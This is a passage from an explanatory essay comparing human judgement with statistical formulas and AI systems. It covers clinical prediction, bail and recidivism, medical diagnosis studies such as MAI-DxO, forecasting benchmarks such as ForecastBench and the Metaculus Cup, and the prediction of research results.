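A formula also needs someone to supply the cues, and people can be good at that even when they combine cues badly. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each sample and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula combining the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did to some extent.

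### A formula that imitates the expert

Fitting a formula normally requires records of past outcomes, which many experts don't have. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist who judges how likely callers to a suicide prevention centre are to kill themselves, and who rarely finds out what happened to them. Researchers can instead fit the formula to the psychologist's own judgements. The psychologist rates many callers, and a standard statistical method finds the weights for age, past attempts and other cues that best reproduce the ratings.

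This formula is based only on the psychologist's own judgements, yet it can predict better than the psychologist does. This is because it applies the psychologist's usual weighting of cues without the noise that boredom, tiredness and distraction add.

Psychologists analyse this with the lens model, so called because a judge sees the outcome only through cues, as if through a lens. In simplified form:

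accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. Knowledge is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's formula and those of the best formula. Predictability is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the outcomes. Consistency is the correlation between the judge's actual predictions and those of the judge's formula.

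A hypothetical judge with knowledge of 0.95 and consistency of 0.75, working in a field with predictability of 0.70, would have an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.50. Perfect consistency would raise the judge's accuracy to about 0.67. If predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, the judge would then rank two randomly chosen people in the right order about 73% of the time, up from 67%. Teaching the judge the ideal weights, with consistency still at 0.75, would raise accuracy only to about 0.53.

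The simplified equation leaves out any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as that a high score on one scale matters only if another score is low. With *G* for knowledge, *Rₑ* for predictability and *Rₛ* for consistency, the full equation is

*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²),

where *C* measures this extra insight. Replacing the judge with the formula raises *Rₛ* to 1 but removes the second term. The formula therefore does better only if the gain from consistency, *G* · *Rₑ* · (1 − *Rₛ*), is larger than the loss of insight.

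Goldberg tested this on 861 psychiatric patients who had completed a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had diagnosed about half as psychotic and the rest as neurotic, which at the time meant a less severe disorder. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient from least to most psychotic using only eleven scores from the questionnaire. Experts on the questionnaire believed the overall pattern of scores separated the two groups, so a simple weighted sum of the scores should have done badly.

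| Measure | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of the people | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the formula that imitates them | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the typical psychologist, perfect consistency raised accuracy by about 0.07 and the loss of insight lowered it by about 0.05, so the formula was slightly more accurate than the psychologist. It was also more accurate on new patients whose ratings were not used to fit it. Goldberg then averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which removed much of the noise, and a formula fitted to the average was no more accurate than the average itself.

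Goldberg's imitation had only a small advantage over the typical psychologist. A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Knowledge of actual outcomes therefore improved accuracy far more than consistency alone. If the ratings roughly followed bell curves, the typical psychologist would rate a psychotic patient above a neurotic one about 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the imitation and 76% for the formula.

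### Equal weights and uneven prices

A formula can predict better than experts even when its weights are not the best ones. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), examined formulas whose weights came from intuition, from imitating a judge or from no calculation at all. For Goldberg's patients, a formula that gave every score the same weight, with only the direction of each chosen sensibly, had an accuracy of 0.34, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. For graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, while an equally weighted sum of three simple measures correlated 0.48 with them.

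Equal weights work because useful cues tend to overlap. A student with high test scores usually has good grades too, so shifting some weight from one to the other hardly changes who ranks highest. Estimating precise weights also takes a lot of data, and weights fitted to a few dozen cases partly reflect chance features of those cases. But people had to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

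Inconsistent judgements can be expensive as well as inaccurate. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a noise audit at an insurance company, in which employees separately priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters, the people who set premiums, to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, equivalent to one underwriter setting a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43%. Nobody had noticed these differences because each customer normally deals with a single underwriter.

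A noise audit can show that underwriters are inconsistent without using correct prices, because two very different prices for the same case can't both be right. But without correct prices, it can't detect a bias they share. If they all charged 20% too little, the audit would find no disagreement. A formula that imitated them would make the pricing uniform but still too low.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be among the cues it uses, but a person can see at once that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

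People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact about the case that justifies overriding the formula. If the verdict is yes or no, overriding a formula helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. For a formula with an overall error rate of 30%, the expert has to find a group of cases in which that rate is above 50%. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li tested how well managers do this at 15 firms that had begun using a job test (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). The managers who most often hired against the test's recommendations got workers who left sooner.

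Managers filling routine jobs may meet few genuine exceptions, while an emergency doctor probably meets more, so the objection is stronger in medicine than in hiring. It was also stronger against the formulas of Meehl's day than it is against language models. A formula with eleven inputs can't take account of a broken leg if that isn't one of them, whereas a language model can take account of any fact that somebody has written down.

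### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because the judge's choice determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, there is no record of whether that person would, for example, have missed a court date. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in any file.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. They studied more than 750,000 defendants in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge a defendant faces. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80, the algorithm starts with the 90 whom the lenient judges released and chooses ten more to jail. The researchers know what happened to the remaining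 80, so they can compare them directly with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. The algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices.

A larger simulation suggested that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These figures are less certain than the direct comparison because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a model of the judges' own decisions outperformed the judges, as one would expect if reactions to irrelevant details in court added noise to those decisions.

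Part of the gap may reflect different aims. A judge who releases a single parent with a poor record may care about the children as well as whether the parent appears in court, but the algorithm would count the release as a mistake.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts in several American states use COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with untrained people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online and gave each short descriptions of 50 defendants from Florida, including age, sex, the current charge and previous offences. Each person guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned immediately whether the guess was right.

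Individuals averaged about 62% accuracy. The majority answer of twenty people was 67% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial score, on the same defendants. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got much the same result. They then changed three conditions that seemed unrealistic. Algorithms did better than people when participants weren't told soon after each prediction whether they were right, when the kind of reoffending was rare, or when the files contained more than a few facts.

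The contrast was most striking for violent crime, where people without feedback were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS nearly 90%. That difference exaggerates the algorithm's skill. Only about 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so someone who always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time. People guessed "yes" far too often, an error that immediate feedback had largely corrected. They also gained little from the fuller files, whereas statistical models could use the extra detail.

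Both studies can therefore be right. People who learn quickly how common reoffending is can match a formula when both use only a few obvious cues, but courts don't provide that training. Neither study tested real judges, and both measured new arrests or charges, which also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop.

### When nobody can predict well

An accuracy of about 67% after decades of work may be due as much to limits on what can be predicted as to the limits of people or algorithms. The Fragile Families Challenge measured how much such predictions improve with better methods. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

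The Challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. Researchers had recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. Teams could use all of them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, material hardship at home and whether the family had been evicted. They fitted their methods on half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The score was

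*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

On the *R*² scale, a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Of 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best team. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so nearly every team misjudged the same families.

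In lens model terms, predictability was low. An *R*² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, almost the same as the best possible weighted sum achieved on Goldberg's patients. Even a judge with perfect knowledge and perfect consistency can't exceed that correlation if the data contain no other predictive information.

This ceiling applies to those data and methods and may not be permanent. A few thousand families are too few to learn subtle patterns from, and later interviews with some of the families revealed events and circumstances that the survey had missed. The Challenge also had no human forecasters, so its results don't show whether a social worker who knew a family would have done better.

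### Emergency patients on paper

A diagnosis can draw on more evidence than a prediction about a child's life six years ahead, because the patient already has the disease and tests can reveal it. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on a range of medical problems. The version that *Science* published in April 2026 includes 76 patients from a Boston emergency department.

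o1-preview and two experienced hospital doctors read the same written records and listed possible diagnoses. Other doctors graded the lists without knowing their source. At triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is and know least about it, o1-preview was reportedly right for 67% of the patients, against 55% and 50% for the doctors. The gap narrowed as the records became more complete.

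The model diagnosed about 51 patients correctly, and the two doctors 42 and 38. A lead of nine patients over the better doctor could easily be luck, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession. They were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. An emergency doctor's first job is to rule out whatever might kill the patient in the next few hours, which can matter more than naming the final diagnosis. "Superhuman" is therefore too strong a word for this comparison, though the model did well to match either doctor.

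The result was still a clear advance on earlier language models. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), previous versions did poorly at handling uncertainty and at listing conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital group, who had no part in the study, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". He added that nobody yet knew how to fit it into hospital work in ways that improve care. In the 2024 version of the study, the model was also no better than the older GPT-4 at estimating how probable a disease was, although a simple formula can be excellent at that task.

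### Microsoft's simulated case conference

The Boston study supplied a finished record at each stage, but a doctor normally has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that includes those decisions. Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or model starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis, with a price for each visit and test.

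One AI program has the full case record and answers questions about it, and another grades the final diagnosis. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the first program makes up a plausible result, because replying that no result existed would reveal that the test had played no part in solving the case.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play several doctors in a case conference, with roles that include proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging the leading diagnosis. In the 2025 study it solved 80% of the cases, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting, while experienced general doctors solved 20%. But the doctors could not use books, search engines, colleagues or AI tools, so the fourfold lead was largely a comparison with people working without their normal tools.

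The results that *Science* published in October 2026 are fairer. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for general doctors who could consult reference materials. Access to references may explain much of the doctors' improvement from 20%, though differences between the groups of doctors could also have contributed. The remaining 47-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

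The doctors still worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this difficult, and neither took part. Microsoft can say that its system beat individual generalists, but a hospital considering the system as a replacement for a case conference would need to see the two compared. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence", and the company's announcement is titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

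Most of the performance comes from the underlying language model. Inc. Russia reports these scores on the journal cases:

| Language model | Alone, with a short prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% |

The simulated conference added only about four percentage points for GPT-5, but it cut the estimated cost of visits and tests by about $3,000 per case, from $8,400. The conference's members all run on the same model, so they probably share its blind spots, much as averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 when each worked alone, but better when each was used in the conference. Which model looks stronger can depend on the harness, as with Astra in ARC Prize's games.

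### Emergency records and their answer key

The October study also used 325 emergency department records, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors 46.8%. These records are closer to ordinary medicine than journal cases are, but they are not a random sample of people who walk into an emergency department. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the collection covers patients who were admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excludes those who went straight to intensive care. Because almost none of these patients had just a headache, a system that saw serious disease in every headache would lose little accuracy on this test.

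Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records in the wider collection and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate and the marking is strict, someone who diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 82%. With only 71 records reviewed, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 29%, so that score is uncertain, but it may well be close to the machines' scores.

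This would help to explain why GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency records whether or not it used MAI-DxO, as Inc. Russia reports. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy. A model might score higher than a doctor who gave the correct diagnoses by predicting what the hospital would write down, including its mistakes. The doctors' 46.8% is far below any plausible ceiling, so label errors can't explain why they trailed the machines.

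### What the written record leaves out

In both *Science* studies, the model received only text about the patients. Brodeur and colleagues stress, according to Michigan Public, that doctors also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A patient's grey skin, laboured breathing or obvious fear reaches a text-only model only if someone mentions it. The person who writes the record has already done much of the perceiving and chosen which details to include, much as Einhorn's pathologists supplied the ratings for his formula.

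The doctors in these tests lacked those cues too, and it is hard to tell how much that lowered their scores. Grove and colleagues found that interviews did not help experts against formulas, but most of the predictions they studied were psychological or social. An interviewer may gain only a vague impression, not the direct sign of disease that a doctor gets by pressing on a painful abdomen.

Real patients also leave things out, whereas the program that plays the patient in the Microsoft exercises answers every question clearly from a complete file. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong, either with a chatbot's help or by any method they liked. The language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using those models did so less than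 35% of the time, no better than people without them. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer.

Giving a model to a doctor instead does not guarantee better diagnoses. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who had GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those who had their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had good advice available but mostly did not use it, much like managers who overrule a job test.

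### Trials in clinics

Tests with real patients have only begun to fill these gaps. Inc. Russia mentions an October 2026 *Lancet* study in which Google's diagnostic system AMIE took part in urgent medical visits while doctors watched the conversations live. Such supervision is the right way to start, but a study built around it is better suited to testing whether a system is safe to use than whether it diagnoses better than a doctor. Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will receive normal care, and researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

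In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a larger study of clinicians using a language model in routine work. It covered nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 of the company's clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that used the model to check their notes during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes, and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

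The clinician still examined the patient and decided what to do, so the study measured how well the tool worked as a check on clinicians more than its own diagnostic skill. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the result. When staff later contacted the patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may be hard to detect in how patients feel a week later.

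## Forecasting world events and research results

People who predict wars, elections and markets often word their predictions so loosely that nobody can tell whether they were right. Psychologists solved this problem by asking for probabilities of precisely worded events with a deadline, and found that most political experts forecast poorly while a few amateurs forecast very well. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as those amateurs on short-range questions. However, most of the systems on the main test would have scored better by repeating the market price the test gave them.

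### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across events, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each consider three events. Ada gives every event a 70% chance and Ben gives every event 95%.

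| Event | Happened? | Ada (70%) | Ben (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election held on time | Yes | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Interest rate cut | Yes | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Peace deal signed | No | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Average | | 0.223 | 0.303 |

Both expected all three events and both were right about two, yet Ben did worse than someone who always says 50%. The difference is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. When someone gives the same probability every time, the average score equals *b*(1 − *b*) + (*f* − *b*)², where *b* is the share of events that happened. The first part is 0.222 for both of them. The second part, the cost of poor calibration, is 0.001 for Ada and 0.080 for Ben. (Three events are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in practice.)

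Calibration is only part of the skill. A forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, and neither of them did. Someone who had said 90%, 90% and 10% would have scored 0.01.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *p*, a forecast of *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. Even then, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), so if the available information can't justify anything more definite than 70%, nobody can expect a score better than 0.21.

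### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts gave about 82,000 probabilities, or about 27,000 sets of three.

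On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that extrapolated the recent trend, and little better than giving all three answers the same probability. Specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory, but even they barely beat rules such as "predict no change". Political commentators seldom get the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, and those who make vague forecasts can always claim to have been nearly right.

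Forecasters became much better when they answered precise questions and were scored regularly. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and teams were about 23% more accurate than people working alone. The researchers called the top 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

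Averaging forecasts reduces noise, as it does with other judgements. The Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If three people give chances of 60%, 80% and 100% to an event that happens, their scores average 0.067, but their average forecast of 80% scores 0.040 (lower is better). The average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, though not necessarily as well as the best one.

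Tetlock and Mellers's team also moved pooled forecasts further from 50%, because each person usually had only part of the evidence. Its forecasts beat the combined forecast of a comparison group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Those gains came from selection, training and teamwork as well as pooling.

Superforecasters have no special knowledge of most subjects they forecast, but this doesn't seem to hurt their accuracy much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and pandemics. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

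Accuracy falls as events get further away. Sotala's comparison of forecasts 300 and 100 days ahead came from this tournament. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found an even wider gap. Superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts did best on questions about the next year and were close to chance on questions three to five years ahead.

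### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

A model asked to predict last year's election may have been trained on the result. Its searches can also leak the answer if they return an article with the wrong date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field, notes that 1.65% of the system's search results contained leaked information. A live test on 64 market questions was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate. Another system had slightly outscored a human crowd on past questions, but an informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result.

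The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test asks only about events that have not happened yet. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it poses 500 new questions every two weeks and scores the answers as the outcomes become known. Software generates half of the questions from regularly updated data, such as inflation rates and counts of riots. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and ask, for example, whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

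The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions. Newer models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts every Brier score for question difficulty. It uses the market's squared error as the difficulty of market questions and estimates the difficulty of the rest statistically from how all the forecasters did.

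The public's median forecast at first ranked second, behind only the superforecasters, but by October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd. Superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

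That date moved several times. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, put it at May 2027. Two months of the delay came purely from switching to a new scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If that conclusion is right, machines caught up about four months before the original date and well within the interval.

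The evidence for parity is that the institute could no longer detect a difference. For the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 41% of the time if the two were equally good. A test with too little data would also fail to detect a real difference, so this result does not prove equality. Early rankings can also be unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but three had fallen below them again by April.

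Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects to the human reference. Its *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company has a financial interest, but the objection is reasonable, given how much teamwork improved accuracy in the IARPA tournament.

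In another respect, the comparison puts the machines at a disadvantage. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out, it sets a single model against the median of a group of superforecasters, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the people in the group. A system that matches the median is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone, but may still be worse than a team that discusses its forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least update the human scores.

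### Copying the market

A prediction market pools the views of everyone who bets in it, and its price can be read as a probability. ForecastBench gives entrants to its main table that price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, estimates how a forecaster would score by repeating the market price in every market question. It uses ForecastBench's newer scale, the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The copier would have scored about 70.9 in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

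Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did reliably better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. About 90 entries might have been exactly as good as the price, and about two of those would come out significantly ahead by luck alone. Two entries were significantly ahead, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that a more lenient test is appropriate for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Both beat the price on that test, with *p*-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is sound, but the human result is based on only 57 questions.

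ForecastBench's own test models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it. So they had almost no useful information of their own about these events, and even with the price, they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Systems that search the news should depend less on the price. Some of them stayed close to it on more than half of their forecasts, but this alone doesn't prove copying, because half of the market prices were within five points of 0% or 100%. People used the price too, and at least one superforecaster wrote that it looked about right.

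The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on American interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than the market in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. But when an event happens, having forecast 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to show that superforecasters have better judgement than the market.

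### The first AI to win the Metaculus Cup

In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake the pooled forecasts of its users by April 2026 and those of its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. This seasonal contest is open to people and machines, and it had hundreds of entrants. AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil and whether governments would restrict data centres, and entrants scored points for being closest to the truth for longest.

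Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The winner of a single contest with hundreds of entrants is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. Three AI systems finishing in the top five is harder to attribute to luck than one. The Hindustan Times report doesn't give the winning margin, and it notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. It was written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, a startup that came third in the spring 2026 Cup.

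Earlier results show how much a system's standing depends on which people it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple system run by Metaculus ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of them, the system also ranked 33rd, behind more than half of the group.

Individual entrants are also easier to beat than a pooled group of good forecasters. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that no system could copy them. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 would mean equal accuracy. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the AI team scored −20.0.

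The professionals' lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team's wins were often by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every AI system. Pooling forecasts also helped the AI systems, since the best one alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, worse than the AI team did. Adding many weaker systems to the pool made its forecasts worse.

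The Cup ended months later, and newer systems may since have overtaken the professionals. But the Cup win shows only that one system beat the individual entrants, not that a machine can beat a pooled team of professionals.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers also have to judge which experiments will work, and machines have done surprisingly well at this. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) presents BrainBench, a test made from summaries of recently published studies. Test-takers must pick the real summary from two versions with the same background and methods but different results. Guessing would score 50%, the 171 neuroscientists who took part scored about 63%, and the language models averaged about 81%.

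The models did not have to explain their answers. The researchers calculated how surprising each model found each version, using its perplexity:

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(word *i* | earlier words)),

where *n* is the number of words. They counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. Both people and models were right more often when they were more confident.

The models may have seen the results in training, because the studies already existed when the models took the test. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the summaries and found none, though this check is indirect. A summary may also contain hints about its own result, since scientists write the background after they know what they found. The neuroscientists had the same hints, so the hints don't explain why they scored lower than the models, but they do make BrainBench easier than forecasting an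 experiment before anyone has run it.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI system could predict which of two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, would score better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task with a program that looked up related papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for 25 human experts.

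The experts did no better than guessing, so beating them is not much of an achievement by itself. The system's score was also modest. Its 63.6% on unpublished ideas is more encouraging, because it could not have read the answers.

Training on past results seems to explain why some models forecast research results better than others. Without it, leading general models did no better than chance in Wen and colleagues' tests. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on records of which methods had performed best matched or beat the leading general models. A researcher, who may finish only a few projects a year, never gets this much feedback. Errors in the records could have affected the results, though, and the study covers only language processing. It also doesn't test whether the predictions help researchers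 choose better projects.

It is much harder to score people's choices of research questions than their predictions of results. A project that nobody carries out has no result, just as a defendant jailed until trial has no record of whether they would have returned to court. Even when someone carries out a project, its importance may take decades to become clear. Citations are a poor measure of importance because they also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper.

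Reviewers' opinions of research ideas are unreliable as well. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas that either a person or a language model had proposed. Reviewers preferred the model's ideas before they were carried out, but no longer preferred them after seeing the finished projects.

The experiments most worth running may also have the hardest results to predict. If a yes-or-no result has probability *p*, learning it provides −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information on average. That is 1 bit when both results are equally likely, but about 0.29 bits when one of them is 95% likely. Someone could therefore get an excellent Brier score by predicting experiments that had little value. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how the answer would be used, which the Brier score doesn't measure.

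### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while many institutions need to plan years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI over such periods, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this. There is little evidence on people either. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. So some slow-moving events are partly predictable decades ahead, at least by specialists.

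Decision makers also want to know what would happen if they chose differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. For example, voters may throw out a government because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad whoever wins. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs.

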